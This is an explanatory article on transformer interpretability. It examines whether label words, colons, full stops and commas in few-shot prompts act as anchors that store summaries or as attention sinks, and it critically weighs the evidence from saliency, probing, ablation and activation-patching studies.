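# How delimiters, punctuation and label words route information in transformers

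## How information moves between tokens in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, and lets each element use information from the others. Almost every large language model is a transformer. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or newlines, and then predicts the next token. To predict well, it has to move information between tokens, which it does through attention. At each token, it computes a set of weights over the tokens it can access and takes in more information from those with larger weights.

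Large attention weights often fall on newlines, full stops and separators rather than on informative words. Where the prompt contains solved examples, they often fall on the answer words in those examples. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, an early twelve-layer language model, went to the special token that separates two texts. The deepest layers favoured full stops and commas. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reported that the largest weights in the output layer fell on the separator for most tasks and on punctuation for the rest.

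There are two main explanations for the attention such tokens receive. They may collect a summary of the text before them, which later tokens use instead of the text itself. Or they may collect nothing and only absorb attention that some part of the model does not need. Both could be true in the same model, and a picture of the attention weights looks the same either way, so telling them apart takes a little arithmetic and several kinds of experiment.

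### A prompt to follow

Language models can do a task after reading a few solved examples in the prompt, with no further training. This ability is in-context learning. Each solved example is a demonstration, and a prompt with a few of them is a few-shot prompt. Here is a small one for judging film reviews:

```
Review: A joyful film. Sentiment: positive
Review: Dull and slow. Sentiment: negative
Review: I loved it. Sentiment:
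```

| Kind of token | Where it occurs in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Content words | "joyful", "film", "dull", "slow", "loved" |
| Delimiters, which mark a boundary in the text | the colons, the full stops, the two newlines |
| Label words, the answers in the demonstrations | "positive", "negative" |
| Field names | "Review", "Sentiment" |
| Final position | the last colon |

The last colon belongs in two rows because it is also the last token, and the model makes its prediction from the last token. Here it should predict "positive". Real tokenizers sometimes split a word in two or merge a full stop with the newline after it, but counting each word and mark as one token doesn't affect the argument.

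### The residual stream and the attention formula

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and keeps one vector per position from the first layer to the last. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because later layers can read what an earlier layer added unless a layer in between removes it. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues think that a position often uses part of its vector to store information about other tokens. The vector at a full stop therefore starts out representing the full stop but can gain information about other tokens in later layers.

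Each layer has two parts. A feed-forward network transforms every position separately, so it cannot move anything from one token to another. Attention does the moving. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices (BERT's base version has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers). A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by these matrices and obtains three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The match between a query and a key decides how much one position takes from another. The value is what it takes. For position i:

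```
weight on position j:   aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)    (all m ≤ i)
result at position i:   oᵢ  = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ                               (all j ≤ i)
```

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The head multiplies the result by one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream at position i.

The softmax function turns a head's scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 and scores of −8, −9 and −10 both give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A head therefore can't reduce its total attention by giving every token a low score, even when nothing in the text is relevant. One common account of surplus attention starts from this constraint.

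The condition "m ≤ i" makes the attention causal, so each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. BERT is an exception, as its tokens attend in both directions. In the film prompt, information can move from "joyful" to "positive", but not the reverse. A delimiter can summarise only the text before it. The first token can attend only to itself, so it holds no summary of the text, however much attention it receives.

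With causal attention, later tokens cannot alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so a model generating text can store these in a key-value (KV) cache and reuse them for each new token instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the text, and several methods try to shrink it by keeping only the important entries.

### Two routes to the answer

Information from "joyful" can reach the final colon in one step, if a head at the colon attends to "joyful", or through a token in between. For example, a head at "positive" in layer 5 might attend to "joyful" with weight 0.4 and add the result to the residual stream at "positive". If a head at the final colon in layer 30 then attends to "positive" with weight 0.5, the colon receives information from "joyful" with an effective weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, even if no head at the colon attends to "joyful" itself.

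The second route needs two layers, because information must reach the intermediate token before it can move on to another. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the smallest case, two attention layers with one head each. The output is a sum over four routes: one through no head, one through each head alone, and one through both. Each additional one-head layer doubles the number of routes. A model with dozens of layers and many heads per layer has too many routes to list, and information could, for example, move from "joyful" to the full stop, then to "positive", and then to the final colon.

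### Anchors and attention sinks

An anchor is a token whose internal state holds information from earlier text that later tokens use. The term comes from *Label Words are Anchors* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), which argues that label words act as anchors in few-shot prompts.

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content explains, whether or not it stores anything. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, uses a narrower definition that also requires the token to carry little information. Its test for high attention is whether the total weight a token receives from all positions exceeds the average total per token by a large factor, such as 1,000. Each position's weights sum to 1, so the average total is always 1, and at that factor a token needs a total above 1,000 to pass. The film prompt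 has 28 tokens, so no token in it can receive a total above 28, and it could not contain a sink by that standard. The wider definition is safer while it remains unclear what these tokens store.

A high attention weight does not prove that a token contributes much to a head's output. Each token's contribution is its attention weight times its value vector, and value vectors differ in length. Suppose that in one head the final colon attends to the newline before it with weight 0.9, and the newline's value vector has length 0.1. The contribution then has length 0.09. If in another head the colon attends to "loved" with weight 0.2, and that value vector has length 5, the contribution has length 1.0. This is about eleven times as large, although the newline would look far more important in a plot of the attention weights.

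*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. The rank correlation between a token's attention weight and the length of its transformed value vector was −0.69 for the separator token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separator's vector thus tended to be shorter when the separator received more attention. The separator and punctuation generally contributed little once their vectors were multiplied by their attention weights. BERT's separator therefore looks like a sink in the narrow sense. The evidence that punctuation is also a sink is weaker, because its weight and vector length offset each other less, and an average over heads can hide a few heads that do take information from it.

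The token "positive" is an anchor only if it passes on information it took from "A joyful film". A large contribution isn't enough to show this either, since the value vector at "positive" may be long just because the word is relevant to a question about sentiment.

### What each kind of experiment can show

An attention map, which displays the weights, is the easiest evidence to obtain and a reasonable way to find candidates. But it leaves out the value vectors and shows only one step at a time, so it does not show the whole route from "joyful" through "positive".

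Gradient saliency estimates how much each attention weight affects the model's prediction error, or loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes slightly. Wang and colleagues multiply each weight by its gradient, sum over the heads of a layer and take the absolute value. With a single head, a weight of 0.9 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.009, while a weight of 0.2 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.1, so the smaller weight ranks higher. Clark and colleagues used the gradient by itself and found that from layer 5 onwards it was very small for attention to BERT's separator, so shifting some of that attention elsewhere would hardly have changed the output. But a gradient describes small changes around the present state, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, warn that it can misjudge how much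 a component matters overall in a highly nonlinear model. It also doesn't show what information moved.

To test whether a model's internal states contain particular information, researchers train a small classifier on them, called a probe. For example, a probe might predict from the vector at a full stop whether the preceding sentence was favourable. If it succeeds on new sentences, the information is there in some form, but the model may not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes reliably recovered a linguistic property even from models trained on data where that property didn't help with the task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that probes extract a good deal even from random features and may memorise their training data, so a high score means little without a baseline. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still urge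 care about what follows from the mere presence of information in a network.

Ablation tests whether a model uses part of its computation. The researcher removes or zeroes that part and observes what goes wrong. If the model's answers get much worse when the label word "positive" can no longer attend to the text before it, that link was necessary for those prompts. To test whether a link is sufficient, the researcher lets the final colon attend only to the label words and checks whether the model still answers well.

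A component can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose the verdict in the third review can reach the final colon from either "loved" or the full stop two tokens later. Removing only one of them changes nothing, which could wrongly suggest that neither matters. If the colon needs both, restoring only one in a damaged run also changes nothing, which could suggest the same wrong conclusion. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes these cases as OR and AND gates. It also discusses backup heads, which become active only after the usual head fails. In one study it cites, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated head looked much less important than it was.

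Ablation can also overstate a component's importance. Li and Janson separate two kinds of harm. Replacing a state deletes the information in it, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It may also give later layers a state unlike any they received in training, which can by itself make them produce nonsense. Zero is a poor replacement because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, it is an arbitrary value to the model. Li and Janson looked for the constant replacement that does the least damage, testing the heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. For the median component, this constant caused 11.1% of the damage that zeroing did. Both replacements remove all information about the input, so nearly nine tenths of the apparent importance under zeroing came from the unusual value. Replacing a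 state with its average did less damage than zeroing, but still about three times the minimum.

Deleting a token from the prompt has the same weakness. Without its newlines, the film prompt runs "positive" straight into "Review", a layout that is probably rare in training text. Each deletion also shifts every later token one position earlier. If the newline was a sink, the attention it absorbed must go to other tokens. Any of these changes might lower accuracy even if the newline stored no information, so a deletion experiment needs a control, such as deleting an equal number of other tokens or putting a different delimiter in the same place.

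Activation patching avoids part of the problem by using states that the model itself produced. For example, it could use the original film prompt and a second version in which the last review is "I watched it."

1. Run the "loved" prompt and save the residual stream at the full stop after "it", in layer 10, say.
2. Run the "watched" prompt, and overwrite the state at the same full stop with the saved one.
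3. Check whether the probability of "positive" rises.

The token is a full stop in both prompts, so if the swap changes the answer, the full stop's state must carry information from earlier words that later computation uses. This is the most direct test for an anchor among the methods here. Copying the state from the "loved" prompt into the "watched" prompt tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary.

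The method detects only what differs between the two prompts. A head that recognises film reviews behaves the same in both runs, so the method misses it. A successful patch also does not show that the full stop is the only route. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to calling a patched component "the" mechanism when the experiment shows only that changing it was enough to shift the output.

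Patching can also produce unnatural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often push a model outside its normal range, especially when they replace only part of a vector. For example, if the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, a patch that combines the horizontal coordinate of one point with the vertical coordinate of another can land 1.41 from the centre, outside the circle. This may be harmless, or it may activate a pathway that ordinary text never uses and yield the expected answer for the wrong reason.

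*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) looked for such false successes in four language models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one task and one method, a search for patchable directions that excluded the part of the state known to carry the answer. Copying a whole state is a much milder intervention than that. The check misses cases where every neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unnatural, so the figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are lower bounds.

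## Label words in few-shot prompts

In the film prompt, "positive" and "negative" each come directly after a review, so each could hold a summary of that review for later tokens to read. Wang and colleagues proposed that language models use label words in this way. They put forward two hypotheses:

1. In shallow layers, label words gather information from the demonstrations.
2. In deep layers, the final position takes this information from the label words and bases its answer on it.

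They tested both mainly on GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and repeated the central tests on GPT-J (6 billion parameters). "Deep" here covers the whole second half of GPT2-XL, layers 25 to 48. The models classified film reviews by sentiment, questions by type, news articles by topic and dialogues by emotion, usually with one demonstration per class in the prompt.

### Testing the two hypotheses

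The first evidence is gradient saliency. For layer l, the score is:

```
Iₗ = | Σₕ Aₕₗ ⊙ ∂L/∂Aₕₗ |
```

Here Aₕₗ is the table of attention weights of head h, L is the loss, and ⊙ multiplies two tables entry by entry. The entry Iₗ(i, j) estimates how much the flow from token j to token i matters for the answer. Wang and colleagues averaged these entries over three groups of token pairs:

| Measure | Flow it averages | Example from the film prompt |
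|---|---|---|
| S_wp | From earlier text to a label word | "joyful" to "positive" |
| S_pq | From a label word to the final position | "positive" to the last colon |
| S_ww | Between all other pairs | "joyful" to "film" |

In the shallow layers, S_wp was high and S_pq was low. In the deep layers, S_pq was the largest of the three scores. S_wp and S_pq usually exceeded S_ww, so connections with label words mattered more than the average connection.

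Some of this pattern would appear in any transformer. The loss depends only on the prediction at the final position, so information that reaches "positive" in the last layer cannot affect the answer, and S_wp must be zero there. The early-layer values are more informative, but S_wp counts all the text before a label word, including earlier demonstrations, so it can't show that "negative" collects information from "Dull and slow" in particular.

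To test the first hypothesis more directly, Wang and colleagues blocked attention from label words to earlier tokens by setting those weights to zero. They then checked how often the model still chose the same label, and how much its five most likely next words stayed the same. Blocking this attention in the first five layers changed the output a great deal. Blocking it in the last five had almost no effect, and isolating random non-label words had almost none either.

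The comparison with the last five layers is weaker than it looks, because information that arrives at "positive" in layer 46 has only two layers left to reach the final colon. The random words are a better control because they received the same treatment in the same early layers. The damage therefore did not come merely from cutting some token off from its context.

It is less clear what the label words had gathered. In one example, a news article with the label "World", the model preferred "World" to the other labels with or without the block. But the block changed its five most likely next tokens from "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human" to a newline, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker and "A", so the model had lost the cue to answer with a topic. This is a single example, but it shows that a large effect from blocking does not necessarily mean that the label word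 stored the meaning of the text.

To test the second hypothesis, Wang and colleagues added up the attention from the final position to each label word across the heads of a layer. They treated the total as a score for that class and used the AUC to measure how well it predicted the label the model chose. The AUC is the probability that the score is higher in a random case where the model chose the class than in one where it did not. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In deep layers, it approached 0.8 for both models.

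This correlation has a simpler explanation. A head that attends to "positive" and copies that word will make the answer "positive" more likely, even if the word's state holds no information about "A joyful film". A further test with LLaMA-33B gives some evidence that the model does more than copy. With the labels "A" and "B" and eight demonstrations per class, it classified 83.0% of film reviews correctly and showed the same two patterns. "A" has no connection with sentiment, so the model had to link it with the reviews somewhere in the prompt.

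### Three applications

Wang and colleagues also used the hypothesis to build three tools. The first changes how much attention the final position q gives to each label word pᵢ:

```
new A(q, pᵢ) = exp(βᵢ) · A(q, pᵢ)
```

If the attention weight from the last colon to "positive" is 0.2 and β is 0.69, the new weight is 0.4. The idea comes from an analogy with logistic regression. The log of the ratio of two attention weights is a linear function of the query, and β adds the intercept that a logistic regression would have. Each label word has its own β in every head and layer.

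Average accuracy on GPT2-XL rose from 51.9% to 68.6%. Wang and colleagues fitted β by gradient descent on four extra labelled examples per class, whereas some later methods, which reduce attention to sink tokens, need no training. Adding the extra examples to the prompt as demonstrations instead lowered the average to 46.9%, so having more data does not by itself explain the gain. Accuracy on sentiment rose from 61.3% to 90.1%, but accuracy on question types rose only from 57.6% to 60.9%. The gain is weak evidence about what label words store, because an intercept can also correct a general preference for one label and the experiment had no control that re-weighted other tokens.

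The second tool is a form of compression and gives better evidence. The model computes the demonstrations once, keeps the states of a few tokens and discards the rest. Label words alone were not enough. Without the formatting, such as "Review:" and "Sentiment:", the model favoured common words like "the" over the labels. Wang and colleagues therefore kept the states of both and compared this with several alternatives:

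| What the model kept from the demonstrations | GPT2-XL accuracy | GPT-J accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| States of formatting and label words | 45.0% | 55.6% |
| States of formatting and random other words | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| The best of 20 such random sets | 41.7% | 52.3% |
| Formatting and labels as plain text | 38.8% | 40.8% |

The most important comparison is with the last row, where the model processes the same formatting and label words without the reviews. Accuracy was much lower there than with the stored states, so those states must have held information from the reviews. The experiment can't separate the effect of the label words from that of the formatting, because every compressed version kept the formatting. In GPT-J, the best random set also came within about three points of the label words, so other words can hold useful information too. Compression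 made the models 1.8 times faster on average, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the task and model. Later methods compress the cache by keeping separators instead.

The third tool predicts which classes a model will confuse. If two label words have similar keys, a query that matches one will tend to match the other. Wang and colleagues measured the distances between the keys along the directions in which the queries varied most. On the six question types, the distances correctly predicted that GPT2-XL would confuse "Description" and "Entity" most, and predicted two other difficult pairs reasonably well. The comparison covers only one model and one dataset.

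### The token before the label

The colon before "positive" may also store the review. Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, call the token just before a label the forerunner token. They propose that the model encodes each text at its forerunner token, copies the result into the label word, and then, at the final position, searches for label words whose stored text resembles the new text.

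To find where the encoding happens, the study compared the model's states with vectors from a separate sentence encoder, checking whether texts that were close together in one set were also close in the other. In Llama 3 70B, the forerunner gave the best match, which improved up to about layer 28 of 80 and then stayed high. Label words matched poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that text is mainly summarised there.

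Label words received some of this information later. A classifier trained on forerunner states could also recover the class of the text from the label word's state, even when Cho and colleagues replaced the label with a wrong one. Its accuracy fell after about layer 35. The heads that copied this information were equally active for right and wrong labels. They also copied from one token to the next elsewhere in the text, so the copying is probably a general behaviour learned in pretraining rather than one specific to few-shot prompts.

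Cho and colleagues then cut each connection in all layers of the smaller Llama 3 8B. The model's accuracy was 68.6% with four demonstrations and 17.9 points lower with none.

| Connection removed | Change in accuracy (points) | Same number of random connections removed |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its forerunner | −30.6 | −1.6 |
| New text to the final position | −28.4 | −0.6 |
| Forerunner to label word | −3.4 | −0.2 |
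| Label words to the final position | −10.2 | −0.1 |

The first cut hurt performance more than leaving out the demonstrations did, so it must have done more than withhold information. It perhaps produced unusual states at the forerunners. The 30.6-point drop therefore overstates what the model normally gains from that connection. The third cut suggests that copying from the forerunner is mostly unnecessary. The label word may get information directly from the text, or the final position may read the forerunners. Since the fourth cut reduced performance less than removing the demonstrations did, some of their information must bypass the label words.

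*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found that in Gemma-2 2B, a direct connection from the text to its label, bypassing the token between them, was largely sufficient. The two studies used different templates, one with the word "label" before the answer and the other with punctuation. The colon's role may therefore depend on the model, the template or both.

### Template tokens and stopwords

In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided all the tokens in the demonstrations into template tokens (field names with their colons, and newlines), stopwords (punctuation and words such as conjunctions) and content tokens (the rest of the example text). They let the model process the full prompt, but blocked the test example from attending to one type of demonstration token.

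In Llama 2 7B, hiding the template tokens lowered average accuracy by 32.8 points, compared with 3.8 for content tokens and 2.5 for stopwords. Content tokens were by far the most numerous, yet the test example hardly needed to attend to them once the model had processed the prompt.

The content tokens still helped when they were hidden from the test example. Llama 7B scored 72.8% when Bai and colleagues only hid them this way, but 54.9% when they deleted them from the prompt. For Llama 33B, the scores were 80.1% and 70.4%. Deletion also makes the prompt unusual, so lost information does not account for the whole gap. But the gap fits the view that other tokens collect information from the content before the test example attends to those tokens.

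The study does not show which tokens collect the information. Label words stayed visible in every condition because their importance was already known. The information about "joyful" may therefore have been at "positive", at the colon or at the full stop. The study adds to Wang and colleagues' account but does not test it.

The large drop for template tokens does not prove that they store much either. On the news task, which has four topics, hiding them reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy to 0.9%. Picking topics at random would give about 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering with topics. When Bai and colleagues deleted all the template tokens, accuracy was 0% on every task, and putting back only the last token of the prompt restored it to its original level. That one token cannot bring back any summaries of the earlier demonstrations stored at the other deleted positions, so its main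 contribution must be to signal that an answer comes next.

Accuracy also depended on the template's wording and its repetition across demonstrations. Replacing the field names with the same random strings in every demonstration lowered Llama 13B's average accuracy from 70.4% to 49.3%, and using different random strings in each demonstration lowered it to 24.3%. Llama 33B was less sensitive. Its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 68.2% with the same strings and to 64.2% with different ones.

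### A label as a key and a value

In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) give the most detailed account of what a label word stores. They studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on prompts that pair short sentences with labels, often invented ones. In that format, the first line of the film prompt would read "A joyful film -> foo". They scored each prompt by its margin, which is the correct label's log-probability minus the wrong label's, measured in nats. A margin of 2 nats makes the correct label about seven times as likely as the wrong one.

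In this account, each label token works like an entry in a lookup table. Its key holds the class of the sentence before it, and its value holds the label itself. For the label "foo", the key would be "favourable review" and the value "foo". Heads at the final position attend to keys that match the class of the new sentence and copy their values.

Gao and Gao separated the two with activation patching. In one experiment they exchanged the labels throughout the prompt, and in the other they replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class. They then copied only the keys or only the values at the label tokens from the changed prompt into the original run. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with the patches limited to the eight heads that distinguished the classes most sharply:

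| Change to the prompt | Full effect on the margin (nats) | Patching keys | Patching values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence changed to the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Exchanging the labels affected the answer through the values, and changing the sentence affected it through the keys. Eight heads account for only part of either effect. Patching the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 accounted for 86% of the effect of exchanging the labels. Patching the label tokens in the same layers accounted for −2.35 of the −2.87 nats from changing the sentence. When Gao and Gao substituted a different sentence of the same class, the margin changed by only 0.08 nats, so the answer depended on the sentence's class and not on its exact words.

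The second experiment is the best evidence in this group that label words are anchors. The label was the same token in both prompts, and only the text before it had changed, yet copying its state changed the answer. (Patching the label tokens in every layer would prove nothing in the first experiment. The two prompts differ only at those tokens, so the patch has to reproduce the whole effect, even in an untrained model.)

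About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write the class into the label token. They again use the direct route, attending from the label to the words of the sentence it labels. No single head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and the top twenty together account for 64% to 92%. Disabling six of them did no more damage than disabling six random heads from the same layers, so the function seems to be spread over many heads that can compensate for one another.

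Around ninety heads in the upper layers read the label words. Disabling twenty of them lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while disabling random heads raised it by 0.02. Another two dozen heads suppress the most recent label. Disabling them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, but the model then favoured that label.

The reading heads can also use the first token of the prompt as an attention sink. When no label in the prompt occurs twice, one of the sharpest of these heads puts 0.91 of its attention there. A repeated label produces a signal at the final position that reduces these heads' attention to the sink and shifts it to the label tokens, so the same head can attend to an anchor in one prompt and a sink in another. The sink's value also affects the prediction, since erasing it in the reading layers worsened predictions by 0.33 nats in prompts without repeated labels.

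This is a problem for the film prompt, where each label occurs only once. With invented labels, the model retrieved the right label only about 20% of the time when given one demonstration per class, compared with 96% when given six. Wang and colleagues also used one demonstration per class in their main experiments, although they got similar results with two. However, their labels were ordinary words, whose meanings give the model a second source of information. When Gao and Gao used labels such as "animal" and "food", about half of the margin followed the demonstrations and the other half followed the meanings of the words, without going through the label lookup. In the film prompt, the model could therefore correctly answer "Positive" partly because "loved" is a positive word, whatever the demonstrations contain.

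Gao and Gao found the same kinds of heads in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The detailed account covers only short sentences, two classes and up to twelve demonstrations.

### Which layers do the gathering

These studies agree that the final position reads from the label words in roughly the second half of the network, but they differ on when the label words receive their information.

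| Study | Model | Information reaches the label word | Final position reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT2-XL (48 layers) | Largest effect from blocking the first 5 layers | Layers 25–48 |
| Cho and colleagues | Llama 3 70B (80 layers) | About layers 28–35 | After the copying |
| Gao and Gao | Qwen3-4B (36 layers) | Layers 10–23 | Layers 21–29 |
| Gao and Gao | Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) | Layers 7–20 | Layers 14–27 |

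The first five layers of GPT2-XL are about the first tenth of the network. In the other three models, information starts gathering at the label words at least a quarter of the way up. Gao and Gao tested the early layers of Llama-3.2-3B directly. Changing a sentence's class moved the margin by −0.23 nats, and patching the label tokens in the first seven layers reproduced only −0.02 nats of that shift.

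The two kinds of test may have detected different information. Blocking removes all the information a label word could get from its context, including that it is an answer in a list of examples. The patching test changes only the class of the sentence, so it cannot detect information that is the same in both prompts. A label word could get information about its role in the template first and the class of its text later. The news example, where the model lost its cue to name a topic, fits that order. The results could also differ because of the models, since GPT2-XL is much older than the rest. None of these studies ran both tests on the same model, so the question is open.

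### When the labels override the meaning

A model that relies heavily on label words should make errors when those words are misleading. Liu (2026) tested this in *In-Context Fixation* by giving every demonstration the same label. In the main task, all eight demonstrations were labeled "cat" and the test item described a dog. Six models with up to 8 billion parameters scored between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Some of the balanced-label scores were close to chance for a choice between two animals, so the clearest case is Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% to 0%.

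Random labels did much less harm than identical labels. In a version with four animals, random labels left accuracy at 45% to 73%, while identical labels reduced it to 0% in all three models tested. Label position also mattered. One correct demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed last but had no effect when placed first.

Liu then spread five nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex", over the eight demonstrations. The models gave these five words 42% to 67% of the total probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu concludes that models treat the demonstrated labels as the complete list of possible answers. This behaviour may be reasonable, because another nonsense word seems the natural way to continue a prompt that labels every animal with one. Gao and Gao count the same behaviour as success when the labels follow a rule. Liu's result also fits their repetition signal,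 as three of the five words appeared twice in each prompt.

The identical-label case is more puzzling because the right answer appeared in the model's intermediate layers. Liu applied the output layer of Llama-3.2-1B to its intermediate states, a method known as the logit lens, and found that "dog" ranked above "cat" nearly every time in layers 9 to 11 of 16, but almost never by layer 14. Wang and colleagues' account explains why attention to the label words would promote "cat", but it does not predict that "dog" would rank higher first. Some of this drop also occurred with balanced labels, where the share of cases with "dog" ranked higher fell from nearly 100% to 49%.

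Patching gives firmer evidence that attention causes the failure. In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 with those from a prompt with correct labels. The probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 it had in the correct prompt. The average recovery across all 560 possible sets of three layers was only 18%. Patching just four heads closed 87.6% of the gap. But zeroing the heads that contributed most directly to "cat" did not bring "dog" back, so other heads can also carry the misleading label to the answer.

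## Commas and full stops as summaries of the text before them

In the film prompt, a full stop comes between "A joyful film" and the label "positive". It is the first token at which the model has processed both the whole sentence and the mark that ends it, so it would be a convenient place to store what the sentence means. Full stops also help researchers. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) explains that two sentences with different last words still end in the same token, so any difference between the model's states at that token must come from earlier text.

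Several of the experiments on punctuation show only that a full stop holds such information, not that the model uses it.

### Removing sentiment at the commas

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tested directly whether models use these summaries. They looked for a single direction in the residual stream that separates positive from negative text in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The simplest way to find one is to run the model on short template reviews and subtract its average vector at negative adjectives such as "horrible" from its average vector at positive ones such as "incredible". They tried five methods, and in the first layer of GPT2-small, any two of the resulting directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Random directions scored at most 0.02. Their main results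 use distributed alignment search, which adjusts the direction to maximize how much the model's answer changes when the part of a state along that direction is copied from one prompt to another.

Ablating a direction removes only that part of the state. In its simplest form, for a state h and a direction u of length 1:

```
h′ = h − (h·u) u
```

If the state at a comma is (3, 4) and the sentiment direction is (1, 0), ablating that direction leaves (0, 4). Any information the comma stores in orthogonal directions is unchanged.

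The main test used Pythia-2.8b and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of one-sentence film reviews. Tigges and colleagues added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept only those that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They also measured the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong labels.

| What they removed | Accuracy | Fall in logit difference |
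|---|---|---|
| Random directions, at every token | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| Sentiment direction, at every token | 62% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction, at commas only | 82% | 18% |
| The whole state at commas, replaced with the average comma state | 81% | 17% |

The study's abstract reports these results as a loss of 76% of above-chance accuracy, with 36% due to commas. Both percentages are shares of the total above-chance accuracy, which is 50 points because guessing between two labels gives 50%. Ablating every token lowered accuracy by 38 points (76%), and ablating the commas lowered it by 18 (36%). The commas therefore account for 18 of the 38 points, or 47% of the direction's effect, which the abstract also describes as nearly half. By logit difference, their share is only 18 out of 71, or about a quarter. The two measures need not agree, because accuracy changes only when an answer flips,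 but the claim of "nearly half" depends on using accuracy.

Replacing the whole comma state lowered performance by only one point more than removing the sentiment direction did, so sentiment was nearly all the useful information at the commas for this task.

The random directions show that the choice of direction matters, but neither baseline tests the choice of token by removing sentiment only at other neutral words, such as "the". The experiment therefore shows that commas carry sentiment that the model uses, but not that they carry more of it than neighbouring words do. Nouns can also summarise earlier text. When GPT2-small completed template reviews ending in "This movie is", the summary was at "movie".

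In a patching experiment, Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8b short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them, ending with a line such as "John feels very". They replaced the value vectors for both characters' phrases with those for the opposite preference (for example, "John loves parties," with "John hates parties,") and measured how much the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous" fell. They kept the attention weights fixed so that the model could not attend less to the altered tokens. Replacing the whole phrases reduced the logit difference by 75%. Replacing only the two commas reduced it by 37%, about as much as replacing only the words before them (38%).

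Full stops mattered more, relative to the phrases before them, when more text separated those phrases from the rest of the story. With no extra text, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens in between, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22. The ratio would also rise if the phrases lost influence, so this does not prove that the full stops gained any.

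Full stops can also carry information about whether the preceding statement is true. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used patching to find where LLaMA models store this information for statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." One group of hidden states that affected the model's answer lay over both the last word and the full stop.

### Recovering the text from one token

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much earlier text each token holds, whatever its subject. Their method has three steps:

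1. Run the model on a text and collect one token's states from every layer.
2. Combine them into a single vector e with a small trained network.
3. Give that vector to a second, trainable copy of the model, which tries to reproduce all the text before the token.

The score for token i is the loss of that reconstruction:

```
Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ)
```

A lower score means that the copy can recover more of the context from the token. If the copy assigns the true text a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.69, and if it assigns 0.01, the score is 4.6. On passages from Wikipedia, determiners (words like "the") and punctuation had the lowest average scores in all the OPT, Phi and Llama models tested. Nouns had some of the highest.

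This is a form of probing, so it does not test whether the model uses the information. The ranking may also arise because the state at a noun has to represent the noun, which leaves less room for other information than the state at a comma has.

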